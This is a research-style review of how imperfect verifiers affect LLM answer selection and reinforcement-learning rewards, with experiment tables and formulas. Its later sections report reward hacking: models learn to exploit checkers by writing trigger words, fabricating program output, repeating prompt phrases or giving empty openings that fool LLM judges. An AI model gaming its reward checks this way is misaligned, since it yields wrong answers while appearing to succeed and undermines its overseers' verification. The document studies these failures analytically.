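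The same caution applies to a cost comparison in that paper. Five attempts per issue by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while a single attempt by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The benchmark's hidden tests were used to select among the five attempts at no charge. A developer who already has good tests for a bug could get a similar saving, but one who has only the bug report would also have to pay for a selector and would lose some of the solutions to its errors.

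### Coverage without a good selector

Brown and colleagues also measured performance without a reliable way to select answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered 128 problems from the MATH benchmark up to 10,000 times each. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best result from majority voting or a reward model that scores each response rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

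Voting levels off for a different reason than selection with a pass/fail verifier does. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that coverage depends on whether the model can ever produce the right answer, while voting depends on whether the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, coverage approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, but so does the chance that the vote picks the wrong answer.

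Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, varied the selector's quality directly. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model wrote 32 responses to each of 512 GSM8K questions. Hou took the correct verdict on each response, reversed a fixed share of them at random, and used the altered set of verdicts to select one response per question. An exact checker then graded the selected responses.

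| Selector | Accuracy with 32 samples |
|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 45.5% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| Checks only the format of the answer | 21.3% |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |
| No selection (one sample) | 20.9% |

Reversing one verdict in ten removed 43% of the possible gain. With three in ten reversed, the verifier did worse than a simple vote. The format checker made no errors in checking format, but well-formatted answers were hardly more likely to be right, so using it to choose an answer was no better than choosing at random.

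Random reversals are a simplification, because real verifiers tend to repeat their errors on similar responses. The experiment still shows how quickly accuracy falls when most of the candidates are wrong.

### Weaker models with unlimited attempts

Stroebl and colleagues established this limit for real tests in an experiment on whether a weak model with many attempts can match a strong model with one. They collected at least 200 programs per model and task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. They selected programs using the benchmarks' original tests and graded them using the extended suites. They excluded 28 MBPP tasks on which the extended suite rejected every program, from any model, that had passed the original tests. They attributed these rejections to faults in the extended suite, which would have made the original tests look worse at selecting programs than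 they were.

They then estimated each model's accuracy with an unlimited budget, which is the probability that a program is correct given that it has passed the original tests. This ceiling rose almost linearly with the model's accuracy on a single attempt. For several of the weaker models, it was below the accuracy of one attempt by GPT-4o. The comparison rests on a simple condition:

P(strong model is correct) > P(weak model is correct, given that its program passes)

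A weak model can catch up with a strong one by resampling only if its accepted programs are right more often than the strong model's first attempt. Otherwise, no number of attempts can close the gap, even if each one is free.

Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct. The difference between weak and strong models was larger on these tasks. Better tests would therefore raise the ceilings. Accepted programs that were wrong also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than correct programs did.

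The experiment covers short functions, human-written tests, and models from 2024 or earlier. Stroebl and colleagues left open what would happen with tests that a model writes for itself, which may also reject correct programs. The condition applies to any verifier that accepts some wrong responses, regardless of these details.

### Why later acceptances are less reliable

Responses to a problem are sampled independently, so the tenth is as likely to be correct as the first, and a response accepted on the tenth attempt is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first. Across a benchmark, however, responses accepted on later attempts are less likely to be correct, because sampling stops early on easy problems, when the verifier accepts a response, and later attempts go mostly to hard ones.

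Stroebl and colleagues describe this with two kinds of task, easy and hard, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. The model solves them 87% of the time and hard tasks 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones, and the system stops at the first program they accept. These values give the following results, where the middle columns are shares of all tasks.

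| Attempt | Tasks still open | Hard tasks among them | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Correct among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 83.5% |
| 2 | 33.1% | 83% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 97% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 11.7% | over 99% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 38.1% |

By the third attempt, the system accepts more wrong programs than correct ones. Total success still rises with every attempt, from 55.9% after one to 68.8% after four, as long as a wrong program counts as no worse than an empty answer.

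A wrong program that passes its tests may end up in use. If a correct program has value 1 and an accepted wrong one has value −c, an extra attempt is worthwhile only if its share of correct acceptances exceeds c times its share of wrong ones. With c = 1, the second attempt is worthwhile (8.5% correct against 6.1% wrong), but the third is not. With c = 2, the system should stop after one attempt. Once c exceeds about 5, even the first attempt loses value on average, so it is better not to use the model for these tasks.

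Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in the actual samples. With c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined. At lower values of c, the best number varied more, because the share of wrong acceptances rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and only gradually for the Code Llama models, a difference they could not explain. These values of c are assumptions, and nobody has measured the harm an undetected bug does relative to the work a correct program saves.

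Average solve rates are also misleading when problems differ in difficulty. Iyengar gives an example from the samples that Brown and colleagues released, in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama model solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but the measured figure is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Differences in difficulty also explain Hou's results. With 10% of the verdicts reversed (t = 90%, f = 10%), the selection formula predicts 70% accuracy from the average solve rate of 20.9%, but the measured accuracy is 53%. The formula has to be applied to each problem separately and the results averaged.

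Adding a second model helps less than one might expect because models tend to fail on the same problems. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH have a correlation of 0.80. Iyengar estimates that splitting the attempts between them would have added about 5 points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

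With HumanEval's original tests, f is higher for stronger models, even though a smaller share of their accepted programs is wrong. Across the 17 models Iyengar examined, f and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.97. If the tests accept every correct program, 11.9% of accepted programs are wrong for a weak model with a solve rate of 10% and an f of 1.5%, compared with 4.4% for a strong model with a solve rate of 87% and an f of 31%.

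The tests catch a much larger share of the weak model's errors, but the weak model makes seven times as many errors as the strong one. Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 67 for the weak model and by about 3 for the strong one, so a developer who moves to a stronger model gains less from the same tests.

In this example, the weak model's accuracy under resampling is lower than its 88% precision. That precision is calculated over all accepted programs, most of which come from tasks the model finds easy. A system that resamples until a program passes submits one program for each task, so the hard tasks, where most accepted programs are wrong, count as much as the easy ones.

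Language models that judge answers without a reference show a similar pattern. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers to more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. As the answering model became stronger, the judges missed many more of its errors, while the share of correct answers they accepted rose only slightly. The judges recognised correct answers more often on easy problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they caught.

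Judges catch more of a weak model's errors, so verification can narrow the gap between two models. Zhou and colleagues found that the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B shrank by 75.7% when GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that a weaker model cannot catch up if its accepted answers are right less often than the stronger model's first attempt. Two neighbouring sizes of one model may be too close for that limit to apply.

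For verifiers that return a score, part of the problem is the threshold. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. After Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would produce. The reward models had given the larger model higher scores for both right and wrong answers. A test suite has no threshold to adjust, so after the model changes, the only remedies are to measure f again and improve the tests.

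### When more judges help

Taking a majority vote among several unreliable judges works well when they err independently. In practice, an answer that one judge wrongly accepts is often wrongly accepted by the others, so the majority vote accepts it too.

In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers are persuasive, and any given judge accepts these 75% of the time. A judge accepts the other 40% only 5% of the time. A single judge therefore accepts 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 47% of wrong answers. With a very large panel, the majority accepts every persuasive wrong answer and none of the others, so f rises to 60%. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers and rejects the rest, t stays at 90%. For a model that is right 40% of the time, replacing the single judge with the panel lowers precision from 56% to 50%.

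Voting can raise precision even when it raises f, if it raises t by a larger factor. If each judge instead accepts any correct answer 60% of the time, and the wrong answers are the same as before, a large panel accepts every correct answer, so t rises from 60% to 100% and precision from 46% to 53%. In general, going from one vote to k lowers the precision ceiling exactly when it multiplies f by more than it multiplies t.

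Iyengar tested this using stored verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The test compared one call to a random judge with the majority verdict of nine calls. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 2.6% more | 7% more |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5.2% more | 25% fewer |
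| Average precision ceiling | unchanged at 72% | up from 57% to 64% |
| Success with 4 to 64 samples | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the extra calls were wasted, though they were worthwhile on GPQA. To find out whether extra calls will help, a team has to test its own judges on answers it knows to be right or wrong. Even then, averages over all questions are not enough. A forecast that used a single t and f for all GPQA questions overstated the gain from nine calls about twofold, because the judges' error rates varied with question difficulty.

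The best kind of selector also differed between the two benchmarks. Submitting the answer with the highest score from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, it gave about 43%, lower than with a single judge call.

Requiring every judge to accept is stricter than a majority vote, but shared blind spots limit this method too. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses chains in which a response must pass every check. If the checks were independent, each would remove a share of the remaining errors. But if 5% of a model's wrong answers pass every check, no number of checks brings f below 5%. The paper concludes that developers should measure f on the model's own errors, because a verifier can be excellent at catching artificial mistakes and still miss the kind the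 model tends to make.

The risk is greatest when a model checks its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each judged its own wrong answers and those of the other five, without knowing which model had written them. All six accepted their own errors more readily, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times higher even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how persuasive each model's errors were. A judge that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 37% and 68% of its own. Using a different model as the judge avoids this bias, but it doesn't help with errors that all models find convincing.

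### The ROC curve and the limit of large budgets

So far, t and f have been fixed, but a verifier that returns a score lets the user choose a trade-off between them by setting a threshold. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve gives, for each false positive rate f, the highest true positive rate t(f) that some threshold achieves. It runs from the strictest thresholds at the lower left, where f is near zero, to the upper right, where the verifier accepts everything and both rates are 100%.

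Dorner and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, prove that accuracy on a given problem depends only on the model's solve rate and this curve. In rejection sampling, the average number of draws is 1/s, so a stricter threshold means a larger budget. Dividing the top and bottom of the precision formula by f gives

precision = (t/f)·p / ((t/f)·p + 1 − p)

As the threshold tightens, f approaches zero and t/f approaches the slope of the curve at the origin, t′(0). The accuracy with an unlimited budget is therefore

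limit = t′(0)·p / (t′(0)·p + 1 − p)

The slope depends on how the highest scores divide between correct and wrong responses. If some correct responses score higher than every wrong one, the curve starts above zero and accuracy reaches 100%. Best-of-N has the same limit, because with enough samples the selected response comes from the very top of the score range.

At small budgets, accuracy depends on other parts of the curve. The accuracy of best-of-2 is p² + 2p(1 − p)·A, where A is the area under the whole curve, which equals the probability that a random correct response scores higher than a random wrong one. Two verifiers can have the same area but very different slopes at the origin.

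For example, take a strict verifier that accepts 42% of correct responses and 2% of wrong ones, and a lenient one that accepts 80% and 40%. When either accepts nothing, the system submits a random response. Both have an area of 0.7, but the slope at the origin is 0.42/0.02 = 21 for the strict verifier and 2 for the lenient one. With a solve rate of 20%, the accuracies are:

| Samples | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
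|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| 4 | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| 10 | 59.2% | 33.3% |
| 50 | 83.6% | 33.3% |
| Limit | 84.0% | 33.3% |

Someone who tested both with one and two samples would conclude they are equally good. Dorner and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any accuracies observed up to some budget, some verifiers that fit them exactly or almost exactly go on to 0% accuracy as the budget grows, while others go to 100%. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right, accuracy can't fall as the budget grows. But for rejection sampling, the observations are still consistent both with accuracy that stops improving and with accuracy that eventually reaches 100%. Best-of-N can get worse with more samples only if the curve is not concave, for example because a few wrong responses get the highest scores.

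The strict and lenient verifiers also have the same difference between t and f, 40 points. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, express the shortfall of rejection sampling through this difference, known as Youden's index. When the system may resample as often as it needs to, their result is equivalent to

precision − p = p(1 − p)(t − f)/s

The strict verifier gains more from the same index because it accepts a smaller share of responses (s is 10% instead of 48%). It therefore needs more draws, about ten for each accepted response instead of two.

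Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models on GSM8K and MATH-500. The verifiers reasoned about each answer before rating it from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged five ratings. They collected 1,000 responses to each of a few questions, estimated the ROC curves and used them to predict the accuracy of both methods closely. On one question, best-of-N gave nearly the same results with every verifier up to three samples, but the results diverged after that. Across GSM8K, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters performed equally well at small budgets but noticeably differently at larger ones.

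The experiments also support choosing rejection sampling over best-of-N, because it was more accurate for the same average number of draws, though this advantage disappeared at large budgets. Best-of-N always draws all N samples, while rejection sampling can stop early, once it accepts a response. However, rejection sampling needs an unpredictable number of draws for any single problem, and those draws are harder to run in parallel.

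### What forecasts have to assume

Iyengar nevertheless forecast success at large budgets from small pilots, with some accuracy. The method, SPLIT, collects a small number of responses to each of a set of problems, with the verifier's verdicts and correctness labels. It uses these to estimate t, f and the solve rates, then puts the estimates into the selection formula. The table compares its average error with that of a power law fitted to the pilot's success rates and extended to larger budgets.

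| Benchmark and selector | Largest number of samples | SPLIT, average error | Power law, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and CodeContests, simulated verifier | 8,192 | 1.9 points | 7.6 points |
| CodeContests, public tests | 8,192 | 2.1 points | 2.8 points |
| HumanEval, original tests | about 128 | 1.7 points | 2.1 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, model judge with a threshold | 16 | 2.7 points | 6.7 points |
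| SWE-bench Verified, highest-scoring patch | 16 | 3.3 points | 1.6 points |

These results are consistent with the theorem because SPLIT uses more information than the theorem's evaluator, who sees only how accuracy changes with the budget. SPLIT has a label for every pilot response, so it can measure t and f directly. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, those two rates determine the ceiling. In the example above, a labelled pilot would distinguish the strict verifier from the lenient one even though their accuracies with one and two samples are identical.

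The theorem matters most in the last row of the table, where the system submits the highest-scoring patch. The result then depends on the top of the score range, where a small pilot has few examples. SPLIT's forecast for 16 samples was 2.4 points too high. When Iyengar replaced the observed distribution of scores with a bell curve, the forecast became 7.4 points too low. It therefore depended on the assumed shape of the tail, which the pilot could hardly check.

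The first row is the easiest test, because Iyengar simulated a verifier with the kind of errors the formula assumes. With real test suites, the advantage over a simple curve was only about half a point. SPLIT also assumes that responses to a given problem are independent. If a model keeps producing near-copies of the same wrong program, the verifier will tend to accept all of them or none, and the forecast may be off, especially for large N.

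Choosing a method takes less accuracy than forecasting its success rate, because an error that affects all the options equally doesn't change which one is best. On MATH with the simulated verifier, the largest forecasting error among the options averaged 11.1 points, but the option SPLIT chose was on average 0.5 points worse than the best one. Always using the strongest model was 12 points worse, because even a single sample from it exceeded the small budgets.

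All of these forecasts require a pilot that resembles later use. Iyengar tried to predict how many SWE-bench Verified issues at least one of 175 submitted systems would solve, using only the oldest systems as the pilot. With small pilots, every method's forecast was far too low because the later systems were much stronger. A new model also changes f, so the verifier's error rates need to be measured again, as do the solve rates.

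## Verifier errors when the verdict is a training reward

When a verifier selects an answer at test time, a mistake affects only that answer. In training, each verdict also changes the model that writes the next responses the verifier judges. If the verifier accepts some kind of wrong response, that kind can become more common, and the verifier's error rates can change as training goes on.

### One group of eight responses

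Most experiments on this problem use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that compares responses within a group in DeepSeek-R1's training, or a close variant. It converts each response's reward r, which is 1 or 0, into an advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The sign of the advantage determines whether a response becomes more or less likely, and its size determines by how much. Suppose the model writes eight responses and two of them are correct:

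| The verifier accepts | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct responses | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Both correct responses and a wrong one | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Only one of the correct responses | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Only a wrong response | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| All eight, or none | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the wrong response is reinforced as strongly as the two correct ones. In the third, training discourages a correct response. The fourth row is the worst case because the only accepted response is wrong, so it gets all of the positive signal and a large advantage. The last row gives no training signal.

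### Random errors weaken the signal

If the errors are random, a correct response earns an average reward of t and a wrong one an average of f. Subtracting the group's mean doesn't change the difference between them, so in a large group the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by

(t − f)/σ = J/σ, with σ = √(s(1 − s))

Here s is the share of responses the verifier accepts, and J is Youden's index from the previous section. If a quarter of the responses are correct, a perfect verifier gives a difference of 2.31, which matches the first row of the table. A verifier with t = 90% and f = 20% has a J of 0.7 and gives a difference of 1.45, so its signal is 63% as strong as the perfect verifier's.

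Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, work out what this implies for a whole training run. If p is the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest version of their model

rate of change of p = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls toward zero during training. If J is zero, the share stays the same on average, and if J is negative, it rises toward one. The last factor makes learning slow when the model is almost always wrong or almost always right, and it is zero for a problem the model never solves. As long as J is positive, noise affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

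To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with groups of eight responses, and randomly changed the test suites' verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| t | f | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
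| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at zero is clear. The prediction that noise affects only the speed is harder to confirm, because the noisy runs were still below the clean one when training stopped. The fall to 0.2% is also steeper than a J of −0.1 would suggest. Rad and colleagues note that responses over the length limit get no reward, and a deteriorating model may write more of them, which would lower J further.

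Of the two verifiers with a J of 0.3, the one that rejects 70% of correct responses did better than the one that accepts 70% of wrong ones, and the formula explains why. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, J/σ is 1.56 for the first and only 0.68 for the second. Most responses are wrong at that stage, so a high f adds far more variation to the rewards than a low t does. Rad and colleagues instead link the result to how quickly the last errors disappear late in training, but on that measure their theory favours the second verifier, which has no false negatives but did worse.

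Noise can also affect the model's final accuracy. Many training recipes include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Rad and colleagues left it out of their experiments but show that with one, training settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a smaller J means a lower final accuracy. This may help explain a result by El Mansouri and colleagues, described by Gupta and Joshi, in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That training used a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes through the data and no limit on the size of each update.

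### Why studies disagree about noise

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that a model could learn mathematics from very unreliable rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, which estimates advantages with a second network, and reversed the reward for every response to a random 40% of the problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Training failed when they reversed the rewards for 50% of the problems, where J is zero. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less noise and, according to Gupta and Joshi, collapsed at 30%.

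The 72.0% is less impressive beside another of their experiments, in which they rewarded the model only for using phrases such as "First I need to", regardless of its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then declined because the model began to reason for so long that it ran out of space for an answer. Most of the rise from 5% therefore required no information about correctness. With correct rewards, accuracy peaked at 75.8%, 5.6 points higher than with phrases alone, and reversing 40% of those rewards removed 3.8 of the 5.6 points.

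Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance on MBPP, the set of short Python tasks. Their reward was the share of a task's three tests that a program passed. When they reversed the results for whole groups, Qwen3-8B's average late in training stayed within a point of the clean run's 89.0% at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. With only 90 validation tasks and a few runs per setting, the uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20% noise, the 95% interval was a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8 points.

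The reversal of a whole group does limited damage because it turns each advantage A into exactly −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)·A + p·(−A) = (1 − 2p)·A

When whole groups are reversed at 20% noise, the signal keeps 60% of its strength and points in the right direction. Reversing single responses mixes up the order within a group, as in the second and third rows of the first table. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments at 10% noise, reversing single responses lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while reversing whole groups lowered it to 89.1%. They ran this setting only twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Lv and colleagues had expected single reversals to be milder and did not test them.

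Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different kind of error. They started from a published set of problems whose reference answers were meant to be wrong answers written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they checked it, 16.4% of these answers turned out to be right, because the original key was incomplete or a matcher had missed an equivalent form. They removed these problems and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct references, and no better than when rewarded for boxing any answer.

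Unlike a random reversal, a wrong reference causes the same error every time the problem comes up, so the error never averages out. The wrong reference also makes the verifier reject every correct response to that problem and accept one particular wrong answer, so J is negative for that problem even if it is positive for the data as a whole. Here the wrong answers were ones the model already tended to give. The model earned on average 149% more reward on the wrong references than on the correct ones, and its responses became shorter and less varied. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

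| Study | Error | Does it recur on the same problem? | Loss against clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | 40% of problems, all rewards reversed | Problems hardly repeat | 3.8 points |
| Plesner and colleagues | 20% of groups reversed | No, drawn afresh each time | Under 1 point |
| Plesner and colleagues | 10% of single responses reversed | No, drawn afresh each time | 3.6 points |
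| Zhu and Kang | 10% of references wrong | Yes | 1.5 points |
| Zhu and Kang | All references wrong | Yes | 9.8 points |

Lv and colleagues used 57,000 problems and report 150 steps with batches of 128, so training covered at most about 19,000 of them and the model could not learn a specific wrong answer by repetition. The studies also differ in model, task, algorithm and measure, and two of the rows compare peak scores, so the figures in the last column are only roughly comparable. Even so, the studies disagree less than their titles suggest. When 10 per cent of the references were wrong, which is more than in many training sets, the score was 1.5 points lower.

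Some training sets have far more errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 tasks from BIRD, a collection of questions to translate into database queries, and corrected 372 (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected tasks than on the originals. Human annotators made these errors, so the result doesn't depend on an artificial noise model.

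### Errors that a model can learn to use

A model can learn to exploit a verifier's systematic errors but not its random ones, because its responses don't affect how likely a random error is. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on a task with an exact checker, so that they could add errors deliberately and still track the model's true accuracy. The task is to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for 500 steps, with new problems at every step, and then tested them on 500 other problems.

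| Error added to the exact checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers with a displayed LaTeX formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
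| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems. The researchers say random errors delay learning, which fits Qwen's results well. But OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after training with half of its correct answers rejected, so a delay can mean a substantial loss when the training budget is fixed.

**False negatives.** A model can usually learn to avoid a systematic false negative without giving up correct answers. In the fourth row, the model stopped using the displayed formulas that the checker rejected and then learned from accurate rewards. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was almost every answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved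 at arithmetic, though later than usual. This works only if the model has another way to express the answer. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model can't learn from its rewards in that subject.

**False positives.** With the 10% tolerance, the models quickly learned to get close to the right value. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the responses in most groups got equal rewards and learning stalled. The word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The model's reasoning stayed mostly sound, but it had little reason to improve because opening with the word earned the reward whether or not its answer was correct.

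The word "python" lowered accuracy much more because it came with a change in how the model solved problems. Instead of calculating step by step, the model wrote a short program and made up the output, since it couldn't run code. For the problem above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Accuracy fell to almost zero while the reward stayed high.

This collapse also shows a limit of the J analysis. The checker never rejected a correct answer, so t was 100% and J could not fall below zero. The analysis treats all wrong responses as equally likely to pass, but here one kind passed every time. Such a response earned as much as a correct one and was easier to produce.

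### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with three-word phrases as triggers to find out which ones cause a collapse. They describe each phrase by how often the model used it before training and by its conditional advantage. This is the average advantage, according to the exact checker, of the responses that contain the phrase. It is positive if those responses are right more often than the others. They trained OLMo on about 60 phrases, one run for each, and report four in detail:

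| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The first phrase is part of the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. The second phrase was about equally bad for accuracy but less common, and it faded as the model learned to solve the problems. Phrases that accompanied correct answers spread even if they were rare at first, and led to a plateau.

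Ranking these checkers by their initial false positive rates would have misjudged how much harm they did. A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered OLMo's score by 6 points, while one that initially accepted only the few wrong answers containing "reason step by" ruined the model. In another test, the researchers halved the range of wrong values that the tolerant checker accepted by allowing errors in one direction only. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the outcome was worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the rewards trained the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

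The outcome also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the checker that had ruined the other two models did not harm it. With the tolerant checker, however, its accuracy fell at all but the smallest tolerance. It could already produce nearly correct answers, so becoming exact would have earned it little extra reward.

Models learn to exploit a trigger only if it works reliably. When "python" made the verifier accept a wrong answer only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was almost normal. Using the exact checker for one step in ten mostly prevented the plateaus. Preventing the collapse required using it at every second step, and in most cases the models kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning.

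The pattern was the same across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But all of these results come from one arithmetic task with errors the researchers chose, and Egashira and colleagues note that real verifiers can have several interacting faults.

### Training on a real test suite with gaps

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied unintended verifier errors. MBPP has about three tests per task, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the additional tests in another five, with no other differences. Zhang then used the additional tests to grade all the models on 292 other tasks.

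Zhang registered the main hypothesis and a margin in advance. The original tests would count as harmless if they lowered accuracy on the other tasks by less than 1.5 points. Zhang also registered a plan to check that programs which failed the additional tests were really wrong. That check failed twice before training began, because many of the programs had failed due to faults in the tests. Zhang published both failed checks and decided to examine every program that failed the additional tests instead of a sample.

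| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra training reward with the original tests | 8.37 points |
| Accuracy lost on other tasks | 0.20 points (upper bound 0.75) |
| Share of rewarded programs that fail the additional tests, first quarter of training | 14.5% |
| The same share, last quarter | 15.2% |

The original tests inflated the reward but had little measurable effect on what the model learned. The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests showed no clear trend and didn't grow when Zhang extended training to 800 steps. By Zhang's final count, 47.6% of these failing programs were actually wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. The rest failed because of faulty additional tests, invalid inputs, time limits or differing conventions. Under an earlier version of the rules, 68.8% were counted as wrong.

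Most of the wrong programs were ones the model would have written even without training. Samples taken before training contained the same kinds of wrong output, and 16 samples per task were enough to predict where false positives would occur in training (a rank correlation of 0.80). On the task with the most false positives, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, so the model was not repeating a single exploit. Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, also showed no increase in false positives.

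The bound on the loss is large relative to the gain from training. Both versions of the training improved accuracy on the other tasks by only about 2 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain, and the registered margin of 1.5 points would be most of it. The experiment shows that this suite did not make the model worse, but it can't rule out that the model learned meaningfully less. Zhang limits the conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs.

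### Judges that accept responses without an answer

Language-model judges have produced far worse results. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge that accepted certain generic openings as complete answers. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs consisted only of such an opening. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed in a similar way, mostly within about 170 steps. The model found the weakness by itself through ordinary sampling.

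In the second study's tests, training the judges further on the inputs that had misled them prevented every such collapse. A new search then found other inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

The likely reason these models collapsed and Zhang's did not is that their verifiers' errors applied to more problems. Training length doesn't explain the difference, since some of the collapses took less than half as many steps. A bug that passes the tests for one MBPP task gets no reward on the next, which would need a different bug. But an empty response that satisfies a judge works on every problem, requires no skill, and gets more reward than an honest attempt at a hard one. In this respect it resembles "python" in the arithmetic experiment.

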